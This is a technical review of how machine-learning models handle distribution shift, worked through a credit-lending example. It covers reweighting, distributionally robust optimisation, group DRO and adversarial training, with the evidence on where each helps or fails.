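# Modelling distribution shift: worst-case reweighting, richer perturbations and populations that respond to the model

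## What is distribution shift, and what does a model of it specify?

Distribution shift is a difference between the population a predictive model was trained on and the population it is later applied to. It is common. For example, hospitals buy risk scores developed on other hospitals' patients, and banks judge this year's applicants using data on earlier ones. The usual guarantees for a trained model hold only when the two populations are the same. When they differ, any guarantee requires an assumption about how they can differ, and researchers have proposed many such assumptions.

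Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a typical case. A model trained on West Virginia census data to predict whether a person has a job was right 70% of the time in that state and 61% of the time in Maryland. Accuracy may have dropped because Maryland has more people of the kinds whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia. Or people with the same demographics may have different chances of work in the two states, in which case the West Virginia data may be of little use and somebody has to collect new data in Maryland.

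### A lender, before anyone responds

In this literature, a population is a probability distribution over cases. Each case has inputs X, which the model's user knows in advance, and an outcome Y, which comes later.

A hypothetical lender decides whom to accept using only a credit score. Applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an applicant with score x repays with probability x/100. The lender accepts everyone who scores 60 or more. That is 40% of applicants, and since their average score is 80, 80% of them repay.

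A loss function assigns a number to each mistake, according to how bad it is. Suppose that refusing someone who would have repaid costs the lender 1 (the interest it would have earned), and accepting someone who defaults costs it 1.5. The risk of a rule is its expected loss on a given population. With the cut-off at 60, the lender wrongly refuses 18% of all applicants (60% of them score too low, and 30% of those would have repaid) and wrongly accepts 8%. The risk is 0.18 × 1 + 0.08 × 1.5 = 0.30 per applicant. Cut-offs of 50 and 70 both give 0.3125. The best cut-off for these losses is 60, because at that score a 0.6 chance of gaining 1 exactly balances a 0.4 chance of losing 1.5.

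The lender does not know any of this at the start. Suppose it lends to everybody for one year to find out who repays. It can then work out the average loss each possible cut-off would have produced on those applicants, and keep the cut-off with the lowest average. This way of training is called "empirical risk minimisation", and with enough applicants it gives a cut-off close to 60. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that the method does well when training and test cases come from the same distribution but may fail severely when they do not.

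### Three ways for the applicants to change

Suppose a rival bank takes half of the applicants who score above 80, and an equal number of new applicants with scores between 60 and 80 replace them. The chance of repayment at each score stays the same. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of X (the input, or "covariate") changes but the distribution of Y given X does not. The lender still accepts 40% of applicants, but now only 75% of those it accepts repay. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) has a more realistic lending example, in which homes become less affordable and the share of home-owners among applicants changes.

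Suppose instead that the lender starts to buy applications from a broker, and the share of applicants who will repay falls from a half to a third. Scores are distributed as before among those who repay, and as before among those who default. This is label shift, also called target shift or prior probability shift, in which the distribution of Y changes but the distribution of X given Y does not. *Learning under Target Shift* (Liu and Guo, 2026) illustrates it with a disease that is more prevalent at one hospital than at another but produces the same symptoms at both. For the lender, Bayes' rule implies that the probability of repayment at a score of 60 falls from 60% to 43%.

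Finally, suppose that unemployment rises and applicants at every score become ten percentage points less likely to repay (those with scores below 10 never repay). The scores do not change. This is conditional shift, a change in the distribution of Y given X. Many papers call it concept shift or concept drift, and *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) names a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a common cause.

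| Applicants | Accepted at a cut-off of 60 | Repay, among those accepted | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original population | 40% | 80% | 60 |
| Covariate shift (rival bank) | 40% | 75% | 60 |
| Label shift (broker) | 32% | 67% | 75 |
| Conditional shift (unemployment) | 40% | 70% | 70 |

Under covariate shift the lender earns less, but its best cut-off (last column) does not move, because whether to accept someone who scores 65 depends only on how people who score 65 behave. People still retrain for covariate shift, mostly because real models are too simple, or have too little data, to be right about every input at once. A straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and the mix of inputs determines where an error does the most harm.

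The categories also overlap. In the broker's case, both the mix of scores and the chance of repayment at a given score changed. Label shift is therefore a kind of conditional shift, but a restricted one, because a single number, the share of repayers, determines the whole change. Without some such restriction, learning methods can do little. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which compares methods for estimating how common a class is, calls concept shift the hardest type for any learning method, because none can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

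### What reweighting can correct

The standard correction for covariate shift weights each training case by the density ratio r(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is the density of inputs in the training population and q(x) is their density in the new population. A ratio of 2 means that such cases are twice as common in the new population, so each training case of that kind should count double.

To see how reweighting works, suppose 1,000 people applied in the lender's trial year. Of these, 200 scored between 60 and 80, and 60 of them defaulted. Another 200 scored above 80, and 20 of them defaulted. The default rate among people the lender would accept was therefore 80 in 400, or 20%. After the rival bank's raid, the lower band is 1.5 times as common as before and the upper band half as common. Reweighting the old records gives 60 × 1.5 + 20 × 0.5 = 100 defaults in 400, or 25%. This is the correct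 rate for the new applicants, and the lender can calculate it before any of them repay or default.

In general, the average loss over the new population is the sum of q(x) times the loss at x. Since q(x) = p(x) × r(x), this equals the average of r(x) × loss over the training population. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits the method to Shimodaira (2000).

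If unemployment rises and the true default rates become 40% in the lower band and 20% in the upper, the lender should expect 30% overall. But the mix of scores has not changed, so every weight is 1 and the same reweighting still gives an estimate of 20%.

The problem arises when weights depend on X alone. Liu and Guo define the ratio over inputs and outcomes together, and weighting by that joint ratio gives the right answer on average whatever has shifted. In the unemployment case, a lower-band defaulter would get a weight of 4/3 (40% over 30%) and an upper-band defaulter a weight of 2, which gives 60 × 4/3 + 20 × 2 = 120 defaults in 400, the correct 30%. But the lender can learn those weights only by seeing which new borrowers default, and by then it has little need for the old records.

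Label shift falls in between. The weights depend on the outcome, but the lender can find them from scores alone. In the original population, 64% of repayers and 16% of defaulters scored at least 60. If 32% of the broker's applicants do, the share s of repayers among them must satisfy 0.64s + 0.16(1 − s) = 0.32, so s is one third. Liu and Guo study the harder version of this problem, where the outcome is continuous and the lender must find an entire function instead of the single number s. The calculation is reliable only if the label shift assumption holds. A lender who applied it to the unemployment case would see an unchanged mix of scores and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

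Even under pure covariate shift, reweighting has limits. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states the main requirement, that every kind of input in the new population also occurs in training, because reweighting can't make up for inputs with no training cases. It also warns about large weights. If four training applicants represent a hundred new ones, each counts 25 times, and the estimate depends heavily on which four happened to be sampled. Much of the theory avoids this problem by assumption. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), a large part of existing work requires either that the density ratio has an upper bound or that the user knows it exactly.

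### Two ways to measure the size of a shift

A modeller needs a distance to say that a new population is close to the old one, and the two common families of distances give conflicting results in some very simple cases.

A divergence compares two densities by taking their ratio at each point, applying a function that is zero when the ratio is 1, and averaging the result. The χ² divergence, for example, is the training-population average of (ratio − 1)². For the rival bank's raid, the ratio is 1 for the 60% of applicants who score below 60, 1.5 for the next 20% and 0.5 for the top 20%, so the χ² divergence is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio over the new population, which is about 0.05 here.

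Earth mover's distance, or Wasserstein distance, accounts for both how much of a distribution moves and how far. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as the least total work needed to reshape one pile of sand into another, grain by grain. The rival bank's raid is equivalent to moving a tenth of the applicants down by 20 points each, so the distance is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points.

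Now suppose that every applicant scores exactly 60, and that next year every applicant scores exactly 61. The earth mover's distance is 1 point. The χ² and KL divergences are both infinite, because no one scored 61 before and the density ratio there divides by zero. If everyone had moved to 100 instead, the earth mover's distance would be 40 and both divergences would still be infinite. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), a paper on training image generators, makes the same comparison with two parallel lines a distance θ apart. The earth mover's distance between them is |θ|, but the KL divergence is infinite however close together they are.

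A few divergences stay finite. Total variation, the largest difference between two populations in the probability of any one event, never exceeds 1. But in this example it equals 1 whether the applicants move to 61 or to 100, so it does not distinguish the two shifts either.

Earth mover's distance has its own weakness, because the modeller must decide how much each kind of change counts. A move from 59 to 60 counts as one point, the same as a move from 20 to 21, though only the former changes the lender's decision. In the unemployment case, no scores change, but some people who would have repaid now default. The size of that shift depends entirely on how many points the modeller assigns to changing a repayment into a default.

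### What may change, by how much, and what chooses

Yu and colleagues argue that some assumption about the type and degree of shift is unavoidable, since no model can generalise to a population that does not resemble its training data at all. Every model of shift therefore has to specify what may change, such as the mix of inputs or the outcomes given the inputs, and by how much. These choices define an uncertainty set, the collection of populations that a method guards against. Kuhn and colleagues, like much of the field, call it an "ambiguity set". The set is often a ball, which contains all populations within a chosen distance of the training population. A χ² ball of radius 0.1 around the lender's original applicants is just large enough to include the population produced by the rival bank's raid. No χ² ball around those applicants, however large, includes a population in which a tenth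 of applicants have a score that nobody had before.

A further question, often left implicit, is what picks the actual population out of the set. Suppose the lender believes that, among the people it accepts, the share in each of the two score bands could change to anywhere between half and 1.5 times its current value. Its default rate could then be anything from 15% to 25%. If an adversary picks the population, the lender should plan for 25%. Choosing the model whose worst risk over the set is smallest is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). If the population is instead picked by chance, with a shift towards either band equally likely, the lender should still expect 20%, though an unlucky draw could give 25%.

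People may also change the distribution themselves by reacting to the model. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a lender who notices that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay and applicants in sneakers tend to default, and who therefore lends to everyone in Oxfords. Applicants who learn of the rule can buy Oxfords, and after that the shoes predict very little. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that deploying a predictor can also change the distribution of outcomes given the inputs while the distribution of inputs stays the same, as might happen if a bank offered risky borrowers easier terms because of their scores. In such cases the new population depends on which model the lender deploys, so an uncertainty set built around old records without considering the model may not contain that population.

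## What does training against the worst reweighting achieve?

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over past cases. Worst-case reweighting minimises the highest average loss that an adversary could produce by making some cases count more and others less. The modeller only has to limit how much the adversary can change the weights, not guess which cases will become more common. This can improve a model's performance on rare or difficult cases. But for classifiers, and for neural networks large enough to fit all their training data, it often produces much the same model as ordinary training.

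### From an adversary to weights

Let P be the training population, θ the model's parameters and ℓ the loss on one case. The modeller chooses a divergence D and a radius ρ, and looks for the θ that solves

min over θ of [ max over Q of E_Q(ℓ) ], for all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ,

where E_Q(ℓ) is the average loss over population Q.

There are infinitely many such populations, so it isn't obvious how to compute the inner maximum. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, rewrite it as a maximum over density ratios r, which weight the training cases as they do in the correction for covariate shift. With n training cases, the adversary maximises (r₁ℓ₁ + … + rₙℓₙ)/n. The weights must be non-negative and average 1, and the average of f(rᵢ) must not exceed ρ. The function f defines the divergence; for example, it is (r − 1)² for χ² and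 r log r for KL.

*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) solves the problem on large datasets by repeatedly finding the worst weights for the current model, then adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss under those weights.

These weights can depend on the outcome as well as the inputs, so the lender's adversary can make defaulters more common at every score, as a rise in unemployment would. It cannot add applicants with scores that nobody had before.

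### The worst fifth, and a softer adversary

The simplest limit on the adversary is a cap on each weight. If no case can count for more than 1/α times its original share, the adversary does best by giving weight 1/α to the worst fraction α of cases and zero to the rest. The resulting average is called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a term from finance.

Suppose a model has ten equally weighted training cases. Its loss is 0.1 on eight of them, 0.9 on the ninth and 1.7 on the tenth. The ordinary average is 0.34. With α = 0.2, the adversary gives a weight of 5 to each of the two worst cases, and the average rises to (0.9 + 1.7)/2 = 1.3. With a KL ball, the adversary instead gives every case some weight. The last column of the table shows its weights for a radius of 0.22.

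| Loss | Cases | Ordinary weight | Weight, worst fifth | Weight, KL ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.47 |
| 1.7 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3.26 |
| Average loss | | 0.34 | 1.30 | 0.74 |

Both maxima have an equivalent "dual" form, in which a minimum over a single extra number replaces the maximum over all the weights. Training then becomes one minimisation, with no adversary to simulate. For CVaR the dual is

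min over η of [ η + E_P(max(ℓ − η, 0))/α ].

When η = 0.9 in the example, only the loss of 1.7 exceeds it, by 0.8, so the average excess is 0.08. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.4, and adding η gives 1.3 again. No other η gives a lower value (η = 0 and η = 1.7 both give 1.7). Losses below the best η don't affect the result, so improving predictions for applicants the model already predicts well does not lower it.

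The KL dual follows from a general formula that Duchi and Namkoong use for every divergence of this type:

min over λ ≥ 0 and η of [ λρ + η + λ E_P(f*((ℓ − η)/λ)) ].

The function f* is the convex conjugate of f, meaning that f*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over all t. For KL (with f written as t log t − t + 1, which gives the same divergence) it is eˢ − 1. The best η is then λ log E_P(exp(ℓ/λ)), and substituting it leaves

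min over λ > 0 of [ λρ + λ log E_P(exp(ℓ/λ)) ].

The worst weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/λ). In the table λ is 1, so the case with a loss of 1.7 gets about five times (e^1.6) the weight of a case with a loss of 0.1. A larger radius gives a smaller λ, so the adversary puts more weight on high-loss cases.

### Protection for groups that nobody has named

CVaR is the expected loss of the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the whole, as Duchi and Namkoong explain. If the lender's worst-fifth loss is 1.3, then no group containing at least a fifth of the training population has an average loss above 1.3, whether the group consists of the self-employed, recent migrants or some unnamed mixture. The lender doesn't need to record who belongs to which group for this to hold.

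Duchi and Namkoong analyse how this training affects a model when the population contains several hidden groups. Suppose a single number has to estimate outcomes in two groups, one with mean 0 and nine-tenths of the people, the other with mean 10 and the remaining tenth. Under squared loss, the ordinary estimate is the overall average, 1. As α shrinks towards zero, the robust estimate moves to 5, which minimises the larger of the two groups' errors. Duchi and Namkoong prove a similar result for linear regression. They also show that the ordinary and robust methods have the same target when one linear model is right for everyone and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. In that case, robustness can at most change how much data the estimate needs.

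Protecting against large shifts takes more data, because a very rare case can determine the worst-case risk and the sample has to be large enough to contain it. If f(r) grows like r^k for large weights, the gap between the fitted model's worst-case risk and the best achievable one shrinks at the rate n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), where k* = k/(k − 1), ignoring logarithms. For the χ² divergence, k is 2, the rate is the usual 1/√n, and halving the gap takes four times as much data. For k = 1.5, which allows larger weights, it takes eight times as much. Duchi and Namkoong prove lower bounds with the same dependence on n, so no method can achieve a faster rate.

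Their experiments on real data are now mainly of historical interest, but they show the method at its best. In one, they trained a digit classifier on 60,000 images, of which between 0% and 10% were typewritten and the rest handwritten. With 10% typed images, the robust model's error on typed test digits was 0.61%, against 2.1% for ordinary training. With 0.17%, its error on typed nines, one of the hard cases, was 10.8% against 19%. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. When the training data had no typed digits, the robust model did only slightly better on typed digits overall (16.8% error against 17.4%) and did worse on typed sixes, as one would expect from an adversary that can only reweight existing cases.

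In a second test, on violent crime rates in about 2,100 communities, the robust model had a similar or slightly higher median error and much smaller extreme errors. In the third test, models had to recognise 120 breeds of dog, and a model succeeded when the true breed was among its five best guesses. Accuracy on the hardest breed rose from 3% to 17%. This result is harder to interpret because average accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%, and a method that gives up average performance for worst-case performance shouldn't raise the average. Duchi and Namkoong conjecture that the robust objective also acted as a regulariser (a constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely), so some of the gain on hard breeds may have nothing to do with distribution shift.

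### Why the adversary has so little effect on classifiers

People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which means using a 0–1 loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one). Hu and colleagues prove that, with this loss, the worst-case risk ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary risk.

With CVaR, for example, the adversary puts all the weight on the worst fraction α of cases. If a classifier is wrong on a share e of all cases, the adversary picks those first, so the worst-fraction error is min(1, e/α). With α = 0.2, an error rate of 10% becomes 50% and an error rate of 12% becomes 60%. Both figures rise, but a classifier with a lower error rate never has a higher worst-fraction error.

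This ranking can favour the wrong model. Suppose a fifth of applicants are self-employed. Model A is wrong about half of them and no one else, so its overall error is 10%. Model B is wrong about 12% of the self-employed and 12% of everyone else. A lender worried that the share of self-employed applicants will grow should prefer B, but A has the lower worst-fifth error.

The theorem covers every divergence ball of the kind described above. For any two classifiers, if the first has a worst-case error below 1, then it has the lower worst-case error exactly when it has the lower ordinary error. Classifiers tie once the adversary can push their error to 1. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the adversary can raise the error only by moving weight from right answers to wrong ones. How far it can raise the error depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with, not on where they occur.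 A modeller who uses worst-case error to choose between settings will therefore pick the same ones as a modeller who ignores shift.

For the lender, one kind of mistake carries a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 1.5, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the outcome is no more useful. If the lender guards against the worst fraction α of applicants and α is above 0.3, its best cut-off is still 60. If α is below 0.3, its best policy is to lend to nobody. With α = 0.2, for example, every cut-off makes mistakes on more than a fifth of applicants, so the worst fifth consists entirely of mistakes. Refusing everyone at least ensures that each of those mistakes carries a loss of 1 rather than 1.5.

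Training algorithms rarely minimise the 0–1 loss directly, because small changes in the parameters mostly leave it unchanged. They use a smooth surrogate such as the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive for a correct answer and grows with the model's confidence. Hu and colleagues have two results for this case. The first assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Under these assumptions, worst-case training with the common surrogate losses has a solution that classifies exactly like the best classifier for the training population.

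The second result does not need this idealisation. Any point where worst-case training settles is also a point where ordinary training would settle with a steeper loss, one whose slope is larger wherever the original loss was already high. With a KL ball, for example, the adversary multiplies the gradient of each case by a weight proportional to exp(ℓ/λ). The product is proportional to the gradient of λ exp(ℓ/λ), so ordinary training with this new loss would make the same updates. When λ = 1 and ℓ is the logistic loss, the new loss is 1 + e^(−m), which is the exponential loss plus a constant.

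For a classifier, training against the worst reweighting therefore amounts to choosing a different surrogate loss. A steeper loss can change a simple model's decisions, sometimes for the better, as in the digit experiment, but the theory gives no reason to expect fewer errors after a shift. Steeper losses are also more sensitive to outliers. If a clerk records a reliable borrower with a score of 98 as a defaulter, the adversary gives that record one of the largest weights in the dataset. In regression, however, the training loss is often the one that matters in use, so a steeper version can protect against a shift, though it is just as sensitive to bad records.

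Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, using two ways of shifting the data, for twelve comparisons in all. Worst-case reweighting had higher ordinary error than standard training in all twelve. Under the worst shift in the mix of groups, it did better than standard training in only two.

### Giving the adversary groups instead of cases

The proofs depend on the adversary's freedom to weight each case separately. As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose sorting the training cases into categories and giving all the cases in a category the same weight. This assumes that the mix of categories may change but that the cases within each category will look as they did before. If the categories are the outcomes, this assumption is label shift. The categories could also be the times or places of data collection.

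With a χ² ball of moderate radius δ, the worst-case risk under this restriction is

average risk + √δ × (standard deviation of risk across categories).

The second term penalises a model whose errors are concentrated in a few categories. With δ = 0.1, the size of the shift that the rival bank caused, Model A now scores 0.10 + 0.32 × 0.20 = 0.16 because all its errors are among the self-employed. Model B has the same risk in both groups and scores 0.12, so the lender chooses B.

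On the Adult dataset, standard training and unrestricted reweighting both had an error of 30.4% under the worst change in the mix of outcomes. The restricted method cut this to 19.1% but raised ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. The increase in ordinary error can be much larger. On a letter-recognition task with finer categories, it nearly doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%, while worst-case error fell from 52% to 43%.

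Group DRO goes further and lets the adversary choose any mixture of the groups. A weighted average is highest when all the weight is on its largest term, so the method minimises the worst group's loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies it to clinical data, grouping patients by the combination of tests their doctors ordered, because the mix of groups may change as medical practice changes. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it to train language models, grouping prompts by difficulty.

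This approach depends on someone choosing the right groups. If the lender groups applicants by region and the share of self-employed applicants rises everywhere, training will have guarded against the wrong shift. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of problem, includes a variant that also allows some reweighting within groups, for cases where the group labels don't capture all the relevant differences. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, replaces group labels with an adversary that is itself a model, with a limited number of parameters so that it can't single out arbitrary individual cases. Michel reports better robustness than with earlier DRO methods.

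### When the model can fit everything

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiments on group DRO. They used three tasks in which an irrelevant feature usually goes along with the right answer. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to predict hair colour, and blond men made up 1,387 of 162,770 cases. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", and the rarest group was sentences that contain such a word but follow from the other sentence.

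The networks had enough parameters to fit all of this data. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group was at least 99.9% in the training data but only 60%, 41% and 66% on new cases in the three tasks. Group DRO brought almost no improvement on two of them. When a model's loss is close to zero on every training case, no group has a high loss for the adversary to emphasise.

Still, many different parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, and one might hope that the weights would steer training towards a better one. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that in some settings they do not. ("ERM" is empirical risk minimisation, or ordinary training.)

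The argument is clearest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training cases. Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its weight and its current error. The total change from the starting point is therefore always a combination of the training inputs, even if the weights change during training. If those inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every case, so training must end there if it drives the loss to zero. The weights affect the path and speed of training but not the final model.

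Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

With the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, because more confidence always reduces the loss a little, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier leaves the widest gap between the decision boundary and the nearest training cases, and it too doesn't depend on the weights. For neural networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues show that the difference between reweighted and ordinary predictions shrinks to zero as the layers become very wide.

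The theorems have limits, most of which Zhai and colleagues state. The theorems cover only linear models and extremely wide networks, which may behave differently from the networks people use, and they assume that training continues until it converges. Some also require every weight to settle at a positive value, a condition CVaR may not meet because it gives most cases a weight of zero.

### Strong regularisation, and what it costs

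If reweighting fails because the model fits all the training data, one response is to prevent that fit. Sagawa and colleagues tried doing this either by increasing the usual penalty on large parameters by a factor of 1,000 or more, or by stopping training early. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of the test data, with ordinary training first and group DRO second.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
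|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

When a model cannot fit every case, the training objective determines which cases it gets wrong. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, to which a rare group contributes little, so the errors fall on that group. Group DRO avoids this by minimizing the loss of whichever group has the highest loss.

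Comparing the two figures in a cell exaggerates the benefit, because strong regularisation made ordinary training much worse on the two image tasks. Group DRO with early stopping still makes large gains over the best ordinary model in each column, of 26, 47 and 12 percentage points, but average accuracy was one to four points lower than with standard training.

Even with a strong penalty, the Waterbirds model's accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of cases in the group and C is a constant that the modeller tunes. This gives more weight in training to small groups, whose accuracy is likely to fall most on new data.

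Zhai and colleagues show why mild regularisation isn't enough. For wide networks with squared loss, if the regularised model's training loss still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to raise the training loss noticeably. They also point to evidence that, outside relatively easy tasks, DRO with early stopping is often little or no better than ordinary training.

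More recent findings are largely similar. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large empirical study in which reweighting did no better than well-tuned ordinary training on most real datasets. According to that study, earlier papers had found an advantage only because they hadn't tuned the ordinary model properly. In the experiments of *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), ordinary training had almost no accuracy on the worst groups, and DRO without groups was sometimes even worse. Group DRO regained some of that accuracy but usually lowered average accuracy, possibly because it gave too much weight to small and noisy groups. The paper's own method, which allows for uncertainty about the distribution within each group, had 61% accuracy on the worst group of the Adult data and 71.5% on average, though this evidence comes from the method's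 developers.

Other researchers have looked for settings where the weights still matter. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies retraining only a network's last layer when that layer has fewer parameters than there are training cases, which usually makes a perfect fit impossible. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) links the benefit of reweighting to early stopping, as the Sagawa results would suggest. Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the loss function to give small groups wider margins, or starting from a better pretrained model.

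### The worst case for a prediction and for a decision

All of these methods look for the population on which the model predicts worst, which may not be the one on which its user makes the worst decisions. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) gives the example of an emergency room with a limited supply of an intensive treatment. One type of patient has very unpredictable outcomes but almost never needs the treatment. Another type is easier to predict, but patients of this type differ a lot in how much they need it. An adversary that maximises prediction error will fill the room with the first type, where a poor allocation does little harm because hardly anyone needs the treatment. A poor allocation does more harm in a room full of the second type, even though the model is more accurate for each patient.

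Whether a patient should get the last bed also depends on the other patients that day, so the loss for such decisions is not a sum of separate losses for each person. Ren and colleagues therefore let the adversary change both how common each kind of day is (or each US state, in their data) and which people turn up within it. Finding the exact worst case is then intractable in general, so they use an approximation. On small problems with eight people, it usually came within 20% of a standard solver's answer.

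They tested models that predict employment and income from US census data so that limited help can go to people who are out of work or poor. For the income classifier, they found the shift that most increased the error rate, then measured how badly the model allocated help under that shift when only a fixed number of people could receive it. The allocation loss was only 14% of the loss under the shift that was worst for allocation. A test based on prediction error would therefore have greatly overstated the system's robustness. The worst shift changed even when the decision changed only slightly, for example when helping some people cost more than helping others.

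## What do adversarial changes to the inputs add?

An adversary that changes the inputs can create cases that don't appear in the training data, which worst-case reweighting cannot do. For example, it can change a borrower's score from 57 to 62 even if no one in the training data scored 62. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) models such an adversary with a ball in earth mover's distance, which includes populations with unseen cases.

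The modeller then has to define which changes to a case count as small. For images, the usual definition came from work on attacks against classifiers, but it describes natural shifts rather poorly.

### Moving every case a little

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard version the attacker takes one case (x, y), leaves the label y alone, and adds to x a perturbation u whose length is at most r. (From here on r is a distance, not a density ratio.) The loss after the worst such change is

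max over ‖u‖ ≤ r of ℓ(θ; x + u, y).

The length ‖u‖ may be the Euclidean length or the largest change to any single feature, such as one pixel. Adversarial training chooses the θ that minimises the average of this worst loss over the training cases. The underlying idea is to guard against every scenario in a set without giving the scenarios probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to work by Soyster in 1973.

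In practice the attacker uses gradients. The fast gradient method approximates the loss as linear near x and takes the largest permitted step in the direction that increases it. An iterated version takes several smaller steps and moves the point back within distance r of x whenever a step goes too far. Neither method is certain to find the worst perturbation. Sinha and colleagues show that finding it is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, which are common piecewise-linear units, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

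In the lender example, suppose the adversary can move each score by up to 5 points. With the cut-off at 60, it can get every repayer who scored below 65 refused and every defaulter who scored 55 or more accepted, which raises the risk from 0.30 to 0.363. The best cut-off against this adversary is 61, so the lender becomes slightly stricter, whereas the reweighting adversary either left the cut-off at 60 or led the lender to refuse everybody.

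Adversarial training is a form of DRO, even though the attacker works on one case at a time. Its uncertainty set is a ball containing every population within distance r of the training data, measured by the maximum displacement, or W∞. This is the smallest distance d such that one distribution can be moved into the other with no move longer than d. Any population Q in the ball can therefore be produced by moving each training case at most r. The loss at each destination is no greater than the worst loss within r of the starting point, so the risk on Q is no greater than the adversarial training objective. Moving every case to its own worst point gives a population in the ball with exactly that risk, so the objective equals the worst-case risk over the ball.

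A limit on the longest move, or maximum displacement, describes many shifts only crudely. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for a single variable, the maximum displacement equals the largest gap between matching quantiles. After the rival bank's raid, the 90th percentile of scores is 80 instead of 90, so the maximum displacement is 10 points, though the earth mover's distance is only 2. To cover that change, the lender would have to let the adversary move everybody by 10 points. At a cut-off of 60, it would then plan for a risk of 0.43, although the raid raises the risk only to 0.33.

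### Putting a price on distance

Limiting the average move instead of the longest one lets the adversary move a few cases far and leave the rest alone. This makes the adversary's problem harder, because it must divide a total amount of movement among all the cases. Sinha and colleagues avoid this difficulty by penalising movement instead of limiting it.

Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of turning case z₀ into case z, and let W(Q, P) be the least average cost of turning population P into Q. With c equal to distance, W is the earth mover's distance. At a price γ per unit of cost, the adversary solves

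max over Q of [ E_Q(ℓ) − γ W(Q, P) ].

Since W is the cost of the cheapest plan for moving P into Q, choosing Q and then the cheapest plan amounts to choosing a plan. A plan gives each training case a destination. A case that starts at z₀ and ends at z contributes ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀), and the adversary's total is the average of these contributions. Nothing ties the destination of one case to that of another, so the adversary can maximise them separately:

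φ_γ(θ; z₀) = max over z of [ ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀) ].

The answer to the original problem is the average of φ_γ over the training population, so a separate search at each data point replaces the search over all populations.

It remains to get back to a ball with a fixed average cost ρ. Any Q in that ball has E_Q(ℓ) ≤ γρ + E_P(φ_γ), whatever the price, because the adversary's net gain cannot exceed E_P(φ_γ) and its bill cannot exceed γρ. The lowest of these upper bounds is exact:

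max over Q with W(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q(ℓ) = min over γ ≥ 0 of [ γρ + E_P(φ_γ) ].

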